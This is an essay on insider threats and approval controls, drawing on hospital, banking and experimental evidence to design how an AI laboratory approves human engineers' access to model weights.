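The best evidence of how common login sharing can be comes from hospitals. In *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017) asked medical staff and students in Israel whether anyone had ever shared a login for patient records with them. Of the 299 who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes. The 171 who said how many logins they had received averaged 4.75, and one had received 25. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) had used somebody else's login,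 compared with 38 of the 66 nurses.

The survey can't show what share of hospital staff lend credentials today. The researchers recruited through colleagues and Facebook groups, and only about one in eight of the people who saw the survey answered it. The question covered whole careers, so a senior doctor might have been reporting something from their student days. It also counted borrowers rather than lenders, and one person can lend a password to a whole ward. Still, the researchers had a good reason to ask about borrowing, because it is easier to admit than giving a password away.

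In the interview study *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most of the hospital staff interviewed denied sharing their login details, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened. The researchers never observed it themselves. Interviewees said people shared logins because they lacked time or had no computer to hand. One physician imagined a busy doctor who takes a call about a patient's medicine and tells the caller to "just fix it".

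People in the Israeli survey mostly borrowed colleagues' logins because they could not do their jobs otherwise. Among students who had received a colleague's login, 77% said they had no account of their own although their duties required one, compared with 28% of working staff. More than half of the students also said their own permissions were too narrow, as did a quarter of the staff. Nurses rarely gave either reason. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that nurses' duties are easier to define in advance, which makes it easier to give them matching permissions.

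The researchers blame slow registration for much of the problem. Medical students in Israel may change departments every week, but getting an account is a strict and lengthy process, so students start work before they have access. Short staffing also contributes, especially during on-call hours, when senior staff hand juniors tasks that the juniors' accounts don't cover. These explanations are the researchers' own, but they fit the reasons that respondents chose.

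An AI laboratory has new employees, contractors and engineers who move between projects, and any of them may have work to do before they have permission to do it. A launch deadline can create urgency, as waiting patients do in a hospital, though laboratory staff may be more careful about security than staff on a hospital ward.

### Access quick enough that nobody needs to borrow

The obvious remedy is to give people access on the day they need it. New staff should have working accounts from their first morning, and permissions should change when somebody changes teams. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff lend credentials could start by measuring how long ordinary access requests take, because the people who wait longest have the strongest reason to borrow.

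For urgent work, Hassidim and colleagues also propose letting a junior doctor use the highest level of access for a single action, with the system immediately notifying a senior physician or the security officer. The junior then acts under his or her own name, and a supervisor can ask about the action afterwards. This kind of emergency access suits a hospital, where delay may be fatal and a supervisor can usually correct a wrong entry. It would be a poor way to control model weights, since telling a supervisor that somebody has copied them does not undo the copying. For that kind of access, the laboratory has to speed up the approval itself, for example by keeping several approvers on duty, rather than let people proceed without it.

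Fast access also makes a request to borrow an account stand out. An honest colleague can sensibly ask to use someone else's account when getting their own takes three weeks, but the request is odd when it takes ten minutes. The person asked can then easily suggest that the colleague get their own account, without accusing them of anything.

Quicker decisions on access would not have stopped Snowden, though, because the agency had already refused the access and the employee who lent him the certificate knew it. Dishonest borrowing is easier to spot when staff have fewer honest reasons to borrow credentials, but an organisation still has to make lending them difficult.

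### Keys, devices and fingerprints

A physical security key is a small device that stores a secret number, which the owner never sees and which never leaves the device. When the owner signs in, the service sends a new random challenge. The key uses the secret to compute a reply, which the service checks before opening the account. Each reply works only once and only for that service, so there is no password to tell a colleague, write down or capture for later. Keys usually also require a touch, and often a PIN.

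Requiring a physical key would have changed part of what Bauman described, because a captured password or PIN would have been of little use to Snowden later without the key. It would also have made the wide sharing alleged at Punjab National Bank much harder, since a key, unlike a password, can be held by only one person at a time. Somebody who has lent a key will also notice that it is missing.

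People can still lend a physical security key. Hassidim and colleagues warned that staff may leave physical tokens for one another just as they share passwords, and a colleague who knows the PIN can then do whatever the owner could. The owner can also give a colleague access without handing over the key. The NSA employee could have plugged his own key into Snowden's terminal and touched it, and Snowden would have had the same access until the session ended.

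A session is the period after sign-in during which the service does not ask for the credential again. A session tied to one device works only on the machine where it began. By itself this doesn't help when an approver signs in at the requester's desk, because the session then belongs to the requester's machine. The organisation also has to specify which machine each approver may use. The system can then refuse any approval that comes from the requester's computer, and an approver who wants to lend access has to hand over an unlocked laptop. This arrangement is inconvenient where people share machines, as they do on a hospital ward or in a secure machine room.

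A biometric check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, can establish that the approver is physically present. It should happen at the moment of approval, since a fingerprint taken at nine in the morning is weak evidence of who clicked the button at four. But many phones and laptops accept a PIN when the fingerprint reader fails, and some let the owner register a second person's finger. If the approval system accepts the PIN or the second fingerprint, a colleague can still stand in for the approver.

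Each of these measures also slows ordinary work, and much of the lending was done to avoid delays. Hassidim and colleagues feared that biometric sign-in would drive hospital staff back to paper forms, where information could get lost. Engineers might similarly keep copies of files somewhere with looser rules. A laboratory would do better to require a key, a registered device and a fingerprint when somebody approves access to the weights than every time anybody opens a document.

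Used together, they give good evidence that the authorised approver was at the right machine and consented to this particular request. This is a real improvement on a shared password because the insider has to ask again each time, the log names the person who actually approved, and that person can later remember being asked. A key prevents copying, but its owner can still be persuaded to touch it for a colleague without reading what the request is for, and every check will pass. The NSA employee entered his password himself, at the terminal, for access he knew the agency had refused.

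## When the approver knows only what the requester says

Even an approver who signs in with their own key on their own machine often has only a few sentences from the requesting engineer to judge a request by, and a dishonest engineer can write the same sentences as an honest one.

An approver who knows only what the requester says can't tell a dishonest request from an honest one written in the same way, even by reading carefully. Suppose the approver accepts 98 of every 100 requests that honest engineers write in a certain way. A dishonest insider who writes in the same way will also succeed 98 times in 100, because the approver sees no difference between the two. A stricter approver will refuse more requests of both kinds. To refuse dishonest requests more often than honest ones, the approver needs a fact that the requester did not supply.

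An approver who relies on the engineer's account can still catch a bad idea that the engineer has described honestly. But if the engineer is lying, or has made a mistake without noticing it, the approver only repeats the engineer's judgement.

### Primed and independent checks

Hospitals have studied this problem more closely than banks or AI laboratories, because many of them require two nurses to check a child's medicine. Researchers call a check "primed" if the person checking hears the expected answer first. For example, one nurse works out that a child needs 2.5 ml of a drug, draws it up and asks a colleague to confirm that the syringe holds 2.5 ml. If the child should have had 0.25 ml, the check misses the error, because the colleague correctly confirms the amount in the syringe but doesn't work out the dose.

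In an independent check of a child's medication, a second nurse works out the dose alone from the prescription and the child's weight before comparing answers with the first. The second nurse needs a source that the first did not prepare, and has to do the calculation before hearing the first nurse's answer. Someone who has already heard "2.5 ml" may read the original prescription as supporting that figure, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

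Most approval requests prime the approver this way, because the requester first states the action they want and then explains why it is reasonable.

### What nurses' double-checks caught

The best measurement of the difference comes from a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. The hospital required independent checks for most medicines. Under its policy, nurses were not to share details of the medicine before or during the check, and a flow chart set out each nurse's part. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts.

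The policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these (1.0%) independently and gave 3,296 (92.5%) a primed check. The remaining 231 received an incomplete check or none. Nurses therefore usually followed the visible part of the rule, by having two people at the bedside, but left out the independence that was supposed to make the second person useful.

Doses with a second check had 72 errors per 100, and doses without a complete one had 71. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. Errors were no less serious with a check. Each check took the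 second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, and the researchers estimated that the second nurses' time would cost the hospital about A$2.7 million a year.

These figures are good evidence that required, primed checks achieved little. They cannot show that independent checks work better, because only 36 checks were independent, which was too few to analyse separately, and the researchers pooled them with the primed ones. Also, nobody chose at random which doses to check.

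Errors were less common when nurses chose to ask for a second check. The policy made the check optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one on 416. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the others, and the difference remained after adjustment. Only seven of the optional checks were independent, so primed checks can sometimes help. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which suggests that many asked because they were unsure, and an unsure nurse will probably tell the colleague where to look.

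A dishonest requester does not want to be corrected and will direct the approver's attention elsewhere. As far as anyone knows, the nurses who primed their colleagues in Sydney believed what they told them. Primed checks presumably work less well against someone who chooses what to reveal.

Other research on double-checking is mixed, and much of it is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two people make fewer medication errors than one. Of the three good studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Researchers reported whether and how they distinguished primed checks from independent ones in only three of the 13 studies, so it is unclear which kind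 the nurses made in the other ten.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, responds to that review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agrees that good studies are scarce but still favours independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. Some experimental evidence supports adding a second person. Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned pairs of nurses to double-check or single-check in a simulation with planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. Most double-checking pairs still missed them, and in some pairs the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly offered reassurance.

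Results were even poorer for urgent work in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*. Double-checks caught none of the 29 errors by nurses that they could have caught before the drug reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step and did not recognise the mistake.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review, helps explain why independent checks are so rare. Across 14 studies, the obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of a completed check does not establish that anyone checked independently. They recommend requiring independent checks only in higher-risk situations and giving staff the time and tools to do them. An approver at an AI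 laboratory would also need time and tools, because looking up a migration plan takes longer than reading a message about it.

### Seventy-four alerts at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, bet on stock-market indices far beyond his authority and entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel the risk. He spent much of 2007 answering colleagues' questions about the fictitious trades. By 18 January 2008 his position had reached €49 billion. The bank sold it over three days and lost €4.9 billion, after counting the profits he had hidden in 2007.

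The most detailed account of how he satisfied the people who questioned him is *Mission Green* (2008), by Société Générale's own inspection department. The bank had an interest in stressing how well he lied, but the inspectors are specific about what its staff failed to ask. Those staff were not strictly approvers, since the trades were already in the system, but they were in much the same position because they had to decide whether to accept an explanation from the person whose conduct was in question.

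The inspectors found 74 alerts, which they defined as email exchanges in which control staff had noticed an anomaly in Kerviel's transactions. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, but could not link the other ten. The earliest alert dated from mid-2006. The bank's controls repeatedly brought the false trades to staff's attention, but staff accepted poor answers.

When a control team questioned a trade, Kerviel often offered to correct or cancel it. This worked well because most control teams had a narrow task, such as making the figures in two systems agree. Cancelling the trade made the figures agree, so the team could close the matter without learning why the trade had been there. In February 2007 one team accepted an email from another department promising that a suspicious trade would be removed. Accounting staff later found earnings discrepancies of €1.1 billion and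 €0.5 billion between the bank and one of its subsidiaries. They accepted the explanation that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty (the other party to the trade) and did not tell their managers. The market-risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, attributed the anomalies to the bank's usual problems with recording transactions.

When his word was not enough, Kerviel forwarded colleagues forged emails that appeared to come from outside firms. The inspectors identified seven. Among other tests, they searched the bank's email archive for the originals and found none. The same search in 2007 would probably have exposed the first five. Because Kerviel chose and supplied the emails himself, even a convincing one gave staff little more evidence than his word.

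Asking somebody else did not always help. In July 2007 a member of the control staff asked Kerviel's trading assistant a question. The assistant, who worked for a department independent of the traders, asked Kerviel and passed on his explanation unchanged. The inspectors suspected that the assistant was complicit, but they could not question him during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. Even an honest assistant who did the same would have made Kerviel's answer look like independent confirmation.

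The inspectors found very few cases in which control staff had broken the bank's procedures. The procedures required staff to obtain an explanation or clear a discrepancy. They did not require staff to check whether the explanation was true or to report a large anomaly to a manager, and most did neither on their own initiative. Kerviel also varied his methods, so that he seldom had to satisfy the same person repeatedly.

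Some of those who did go further got no support. In April and May 2007 control staff told two of the managers above Kerviel that his explanations were inconsistent, and neither reacted. His direct manager told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer the control departments' questions. Those departments were also overstretched, because trading volumes had doubled in a year and the team that supported the traders was, in the inspectors' description, chronically short of staff. PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting firm that reviewed the case separately, found that the control functions lacked the resources to match the traders' activity, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

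The last alert came on 7 January 2008, when the bank's risk systems showed an enormous exposure to one outside firm, created by eight of Kerviel's fictitious trades. An employee asked him about it the next day, and later admitted to the inspectors that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January. The warning disappeared from the daily report on the 10th, and the risk department considered the problem solved.

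This time, however, the finance department had received a copy of the data on 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled any of the trades. On 15 January it used that copy to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold, and the eight trades pushed the figure far above what anyone expected. Kerviel said he had already cancelled them, but the capital calculation still needed an explanation. He claimed that an accounting team had approved his treatment of the trades, but a member of that team looked for a record of the approval and found none. Meanwhile, the operations department vouched for the trades, relying on confirmations that Kerviel had forged.

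At a meeting on 17 January Kerviel changed his story. He had learned that the calculation came out so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with the outside firm, so he named a different firm as the true counterparty. The next day he supplied a forged document to support the claim. An employee who had taken charge of the case then suggested telephoning the second firm. The call, on Saturday 19 January, revealed that the trades were fictitious.

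The telephone call required none of the specialised knowledge that Kerviel's colleagues had struggled with. The caller only had to ask a simple question of someone Kerviel had not briefed. The finance department's data had helped for a similar reason. Kerviel could cancel a trade in the live system, but not remove it from a file that another department already held.

### The same habit at UBS

In September 2011 UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader in its London branch, had lost $2.3 billion and hidden the losing positions behind fictitious trades. A jury later convicted him of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million. Its *Final Notice* (2012) describes staff who saw their job as helping traders clear "breaks", which are entries that don't match between two systems or parties. Staff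 cleared them based on what the traders said, and junior employees stopped looking closely at Adoboli's desk because they expected it to produce a lot of breaks.

That August, Adoboli explained one group of breaks by saying he had been too busy to book the right trades and had entered others instead. His managers accepted this account without properly investigating it, and told him in writing that what he had done was unacceptable. That month he also requested adjustments that suspended $1.6 billion of profit and loss from the bank's reports, and a junior controller did not adequately challenge the requests or pass them to a superior.

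After the losses at Société Générale, UBS reviewed its own controls in 2008 and found that its support and control staff were weak at challenging traders. In December 2010 a follow-up review concluded that communication and training had dealt with the weakness. UBS's own losses came to light nine months later. Training may have made some staff more willing to ask questions, but a junior employee who receives a fluent answer also needs a way to check it.

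### A mistaken credit at Citigroup

Two people can also approve a wrong figure when nobody is trying to deceive them. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing both missed the error.

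A third employee caught the payment 90 minutes after it posted, having noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, Fortune (2025) reports. That employee was therefore looking at the payment's effect on the bank's books as well as the payment entry. The bank reversed the transaction several hours later, and no money left Citigroup. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) cites a spokesperson who said that a payment of that size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped it. It also cites an internal report that counted ten near misses of at least $1 billion at the bank that year, down from 13 the year before.

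The mistake may have started with the software. *Third-Largest US Bank Adds $81,000,000,000,000 To Customer's Account Balance* (2025), a second-hand account from the cryptocurrency news site The Daily Hodl, reports that an employee was working in a rarely used system and failed to correct a field that already contained 15 zeros. None of these accounts describes what the second official saw on the screen, so we can't tell whether the check was primed. But $81 trillion was more than one and a half times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500, so even someone without banking expertise could see that it was wrong. The second official probably did not compare the amount with the original instruction.

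### What the approval screen should show

A laboratory can make that comparison much easier by changing what it shows the approver. Suppose an engineer asks to copy a model to new machines and writes: "Four hours' access to the weights for the planned migration." The approver can consider whether the engineer works on migrations, whether one is due, and whether four hours sounds reasonable, but can't tell from the text where the files will go or how much the engineer will copy.

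Now suppose the screen adds four facts from systems that the engineer cannot edit. The model consists of 500 billion numbers stored at two bytes each, so a complete copy should take up about one terabyte. Two engineers have sent the same sentence, but only one of them is honest:

| Fact on the screen | Honest request | Dishonest request | What the approver can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | The new machines named in the migration plan | A storage area outside the plan | The files are going somewhere else |
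| Data size | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes | The request covers more than one copy of one model |
| Owner of the destination | The infrastructure team | The requester | Nobody else is responsible for the place where the copy will sit |
| Ticket (the record of the planned work) | Open, created by the infrastructure team | Closed last week | The migration has already finished |

With the free text alone, the approver has to accept both requests or refuse both. With the added facts, even an approver who knows nothing about the engineer's character can tell them apart. An innocent explanation is still possible, for instance if the migration plan is out of date. Asking only the engineer would repeat what Kerviel's colleagues did, so the approver should confirm the change with the infrastructure team.

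Some of these facts may not be independent of the requester. An engineer may be able to give a storage area a name that matches the migration, so the screen has to take the area's owner from the laboratory's inventory, not from the name. Many engineers can also open or edit tickets, so the screen should show who created the ticket, whether anyone has changed it since, and who besides the requester agreed to the work. If the requester administers the inventory or the ticket system, the laboratory needs to get those facts from another source. When a fact is unavailable, the screen should leave its field visibly empty instead of filling it with the requester's description.

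Approvers also need something to compare the facts with. The screen should show the expected size and destination next to the requested ones and mark any difference, because "3 terabytes" means little to someone who doesn't know how large the model is. An approver who has to open three other programs to find the plan will often skip that step on a busy day, as the nurses skipped their independent checks.

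The order in which the approver sees the information also matters, because the engineer's reason primes the approver. A screen could show the facts from the laboratory's systems first and reveal the reason only after the approver has looked at them. For the most sensitive transfers, the approver could look up the planned destination and enter it before seeing the one in the request, and the software would then compare the two. This would be an independent check as nurses use the term. It would take several minutes each time, and the Sydney study included too few independent checks to estimate how much the laboratory would gain.

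The system should permit only what the approver agreed to. If the approval screen shows one destination but the engineer receives four hours of general access to the weights, the engineer can submit an honest-looking request and then copy the files somewhere else. The software should limit access to the files and destination shown on the screen, and require a new approval if either changes.

A dishonest engineer who is really carrying out the migration will still pass, because every fact on the screen will be true. The screen can show the approver that the copy is going to the right place, but not what the engineer means to do with it once it arrives. The approver also has to trust the display, which attackers can alter, as they did at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

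## When approvers are chosen, share responsibility or collude

A good approval screen helps only if the approver reads it carefully. Colleagues usually know who on the team asks questions and who clicks straight through, so a dishonest engineer who can choose the approver will favour someone who won't ask questions. If the first approver refuses, the engineer may also be able to ask another.

### Asking until somebody agrees

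A small calculation gives a rough idea of how much that freedom helps an insider. Suppose an engineer gives a false reason for wanting the weights and can ask up to *k* approvers, one after another. Each approver accepts the reason with probability *p*. An approver who refuses reports the refusal with probability *r*, and a report ends the attempt. If the refusal goes unreported, the engineer asks the next approver.

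After each request, the chance that the engineer has failed but can carry on is *x* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The engineer therefore succeeds at the first request with probability *p*, at the second with probability *px*, at the third with probability *px*², and so on. Adding up the *k* terms gives the overall chance of success:

*p* + *px* + *px*² + … + *px*^(*k*−1) = *p*(1 − *x*^*k*) / (1 − *x*)

With *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, *x* is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the engineer succeeds about 69% of the time. If approvers report half of their refusals, the figure falls to about 33%. If the laboratory assigns one approver, whose decision is final, the engineer succeeds 20% of the time.

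| Share of refusals reported | One approver | Up to three | Up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 10% | 20% | 45% | 69% |
| 50% | 20% | 31% | 33% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a laboratory would do much better to assign one of its ten approvers, without further training, than to train them all and let the engineer choose. If training halved each approver's chance of accepting a false reason, to one in ten, and 10% of refusals were reported, the engineer would still succeed 46% of the time.

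### Approvers who think alike, and approvers who don't

The calculation assumes that all approvers are equally easy to fool and that each judges independently of the others. Neither assumption is likely to be true of colleagues.

Approvers on one team tend to know the same things, so a reason that convinces one may convince them all. In the extreme case, one false reason in five convinces everybody and the rest convince nobody. The engineer then gains nothing by asking ten people, and the laboratory gains nothing from a second signature, because every approver gives the same answer. Two approvers who always agree would both accept a false reason 20% of the time, compared with 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if they judged independently.

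Differences between approvers help the engineer. Suppose two of the ten accept a false reason 60% of the time and the other eight only 10% of the time. An engineer who is assigned an approver at random still succeeds 20% of the time. An engineer who knows the team asks one of the two lenient approvers first and succeeds 60% of the time, with no refusal to report. Trying the other lenient approver next raises the overall chance of success to 82% if approvers report one refusal in ten, and to 72% if they report half. Reporting refusals is therefore a weak defence against an engineer who asks a lenient approver first.

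An approver who refuses will also often say why, and the requester can then give the next approver a better story. Jérôme Kerviel did much the same at Société Générale when he named a new counterparty once he understood what was wrong with his first explanation. The model leaves out this learning, so it probably understates the value of a second attempt.

So the 69% could be too high or too low for a real team. Assigning the approver still looks right, because choosing the approver helps the requester in every version except the one where all approvers think alike. In that version, assigning the approver does no harm.

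### Whether a second signature adds care

A laboratory might respond by asking for two approvals on each request instead of one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts proposed a similar response, urging Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards could leave a site less secure, and gave three reasons.

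A single fault can defeat all the guards together, which engineers call a common-mode error. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses an aircraft to explain this. More engines make it less likely that the aircraft loses all power, but more likely that one of them catches fire and brings it down. Among guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider who helps the attackers. According to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Two honest approvers can also fail together, for instance if they both rely on the same altered ticket or answer to the same impatient manager.

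Sagan's next reason was shirking, since people take less care when they expect somebody else to check. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, but nobody knows whether ten would have spotted the switches.

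The last reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. Norman compares it to driving faster with a seat belt on. An engineer might ask for wider access than the job needs, trusting the approvers to object if the extra access matters.

These effects outweigh the benefit of adding another person only if they are large enough. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that no public data existed on their size. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard was 75% effective, and each added guard lowered every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six achieved nothing. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. With a reduction of 5% per guard, the force as a whole soon became almost perfectly effective as guards were added.

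The second guard is worth having even on Sagan's assumptions. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, one guard stops 75% of attacks, two stop 84%, three stop 83% and five stop only 56%. Protection weakens as more and more guards are added, but two-person approval usually adds only one or two people.

The same arithmetic applies to signatures. Suppose an approver working alone accepts 20% of false reasons. If two approvers judge independently, adding the second makes the laboratory less secure only if shirking raises each approver's rate above about 45%. But if the second approver signs whatever the first has signed, and the first, expecting a second check, accepts 30% of false reasons, then 30% get both signatures and the laboratory is less secure than it was with one approver.

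Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three effects in a growing guard force. Common-mode errors made adding guards backfire and shirking made the damage worse, but overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. Because the simulation is built from Sagan's hypotheses, it can test whether they produce the results he predicted, but it can't measure how careless real guards become.

### What two officials did with a bribe

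Economists have measured how people's decisions change when a second person must agree, a rule they call the "four-eyes principle", mostly in games about bribery. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, recruited 192 people in Munich to play one. A briber could send money to an official, and the experimenter tripled it. An official who kept the money could then do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official a little, earned the briber a good deal, and cost the public more than the two of them gained together. The public's loss fell on either other participants or a donation to the charity Doctors without Borders.

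In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two officials had to agree. The pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Adding a second official made corruption more common, even though that official had a veto. Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received as much from a bribe as a single official would have, and 42% when the two had to split the bribe.

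This happened because officials who objected at first often gave way. In the version with full payment for both, the two officials initially disagreed over 32% of the deals, and 73% of those still ended in corruption. In the version with shared payment, they disagreed over 39%, and 53% of those ended in corruption. If every objector had held out, the pairs would have completed 24% and 22% of the deals respectively, about the same as officials working alone. In the officials' messages, 56% of statements were about how to earn more from the briber over time, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

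Other researchers disagree about whether a second person makes bribery more common. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared individuals with groups in China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt both in offering and in taking bribes. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018) ran a game in which two people on the briber's side had to agree before either could pay. These pairs bribed less than individuals when the game went on for several rounds, but not when they played only once.

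Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that the groups that became more corrupt in these studies could talk among themselves, while Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers could not. Horten, then a student at the University of Passau, tested the effect of talking in a seminar project with 177 people. Two officials each had to accept or refuse a bribe, and the bribe worked only if both accepted. In half of the conditions, the officials could chat for 30 seconds first. The participants earned free snacks, and for every corrupt deal Horten tore up a blank sheet of paper to represent the harm to society.

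Without the chat, each official accepted 50% of the bribes and the two jointly accepted 25%, the rate expected from two independent judgements (0.5 × 0.5). With the chat, each official accepted 52%, but the two jointly accepted 41%. Talking made the officials agree more often without making either noticeably more corrupt. Split decisions fell from 50% to 21%, and joint refusals rose from 25% to 38%. Under a two-person rule, a split decision already counts as a refusal, so only the extra joint acceptances changed the outcome.

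Officials who chatted in Horten's experiment moved towards honesty almost as often as towards corruption, while those in Schikora's mostly moved towards corruption. Schikora kept the same officials and bribers together for ten rounds, so refusing a bribe could lose the pair later bribes. Horten shuffled the groups after every round, so the officials had no relationship to protect. This probably explains an important part of the difference, although the payments and the rules for talking also differed.

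Horten's project was small and snacks are a weak incentive, but its lesson for approvals is easy to apply. When a request needs two approvers, each should record a decision before hearing the other's. They can discuss a disagreement afterwards, but the first decisions should stay on the record so that anyone can see whether an objector changed sides.

### Lying for a partner

The officials in these games profited from saying yes, but most approvers don't. An experiment on pairs who lie together gives some idea of how much that difference matters. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) asked one player to roll a die in private and report the number. A second player saw the report, then privately rolled another die and reported the result. If the reports matched, each player earned that number in euros. If not, neither earned anything. Each pair did this 20 times.

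Honest players would have matched 16.7% of the time. The 20 pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, and half of the second players reported one in every round. People who rolled both dice alone reported matches 55% of the time. Having a partner seems to have made lying easier, though the partner could easily have discouraged it by acting as a witness.

Matches fell sharply, to about 42%, when the second player received one euro whatever happened. This condition comes closest to the position of an honest approver, who earns the same salary whether they approve or refuse. But a fixed salary offers limited protection, because many second players still lied to help a stranger who could do nothing for them in return.

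Approvers and requesters usually know each other. Two engineers who approve each other's requests all year each have a reason to keep the other happy, even if neither earns a bonus for it. In Weisel and Shalvi's main experiment, five first players reported rolling a six in every round, which made it obvious that they were lying. All five of their partners then reported a matching roll every time, compared with five of the other 15 partners. An approver who sees a colleague openly bend a rule may likewise take it as permission.

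*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental conditions of this general kind, with 10,923 participants. It confirmed that people lie more when their partners lie and as a task goes on. People lied less when lying harmed somebody outside the group. However, the paper found no overall effect of whether the members' payments were aligned, which seems to contradict Weisel and Shalvi.

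The two comparisons differ slightly. The pooled analysis counted pay as misaligned even if everyone profited from lying and one member merely profited more, whereas Weisel and Shalvi saw their largest falls when one player's pay did not depend on the lie at all. It therefore seems reasonable to keep approvers' bonuses separate from the launches they approve, but a laboratory shouldn't expect too much from this.

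Leib and colleagues included only experiments in which nobody could catch or punish a liar. An approver whose name goes into an audit log has more to lose, so how often people lied in these experiments is probably a poor guide to how often they would lie in an AI laboratory. The way partners influenced each other is more likely to carry over to that setting.

### The inside man at Brink's-Mat

An insider can also help outsiders defeat a two-person rule without being one of the two people. At a warehouse near Heathrow run by the security company Brink's-Mat, no guard could open the vault alone, because two guards each held keys and knew part of the combination. Early on 26 November 1983, six armed, masked men entered the warehouse and singled out those two guards, poured a flammable liquid over them and threatened them until they opened the vault. The robbers left with three tons of gold.

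Pedersen recounts that one of the employees who appeared to be a victim that morning was working with the robbers. He had given them a key to the front door, information about the alarms, and the identities of the two guards. Neither guard was his accomplice. Dividing the combination had ensured that no single guard could sell the robbers access to the vault, but it did not stop an employee from telling them which guards to threaten.

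Threats against both keyholders call for other measures, such as a time delay, but the case is also relevant to persuasion. If everyone knows which two people approve access to the weights, a dishonest colleague has months to befriend them, do them favours and learn what each of them checks. A system that picks the approver only after a request arrives gives that colleague much less opportunity to prepare.

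### Taking the choice away from the requester

Random assignment stops the requester from picking the most lenient approver and makes collusion harder to arrange. If an insider has one accomplice among the approvers, the system picks that accomplice one time in 19 when the pool has 20 people, including the insider, and one time in four when it has five.

If the insider can withdraw a request and resubmit it, each submission gives another chance of drawing the accomplice. After ten submissions, the chance of having drawn the accomplice at least once is 42% with the pool of 20 and 94% with the pool of five. A request resubmitted for the same purpose should therefore go to the same approver, and if that approver is absent, the system, not the requester, should choose the replacement.

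Approvers from another team owe the requester fewer favours and don't depend on the same launch, but they also know less about the work. The nurses who refused to give an overdose of Valium knew the drug, but an approver from outside the team may not know what a normal migration looks like. For the few requests that could do the most damage, a laboratory could require one approver who knows the system and another, randomly assigned, from a different part of the organisation. They would have different weaknesses, so the same story would be less likely to fool both. For all other requests, the approval screen has to show the facts that an outsider wouldn't know.

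NIST advises organisations to consider rotating approvers, which breaks up relationships before they turn into collusion. The experimental support is indirect. Lying grew over time in the studies that Leib and colleagues pooled, and Schikora's fixed groups became more corrupt in a way that Horten's reshuffled groups did not. None of these researchers rotated approvers in a real organisation. Rotation also brings in people who have yet to learn which requests are unusual, and if everyone can see the rota, a requester can wait for a lenient approver's turn. Banks pursue a similar aim by requiring employees to take leave while someone else does their work.

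Rotation and random assignment do little about two people who have already broken a rule together and now have a reason to protect each other. Leib suggests in *Scientific American* that people who come forward about wrongdoing be forgiven for their own part in it. An approver who once passed an improper request could then report it instead of feeling bound to pass another. The laboratory would need to limit the offer, since a promise to forgive everything would encourage people to break rules and count on being forgiven later. The offer might cover approvers who report a bad approval before any investigation starts, but exclude anyone who took money.

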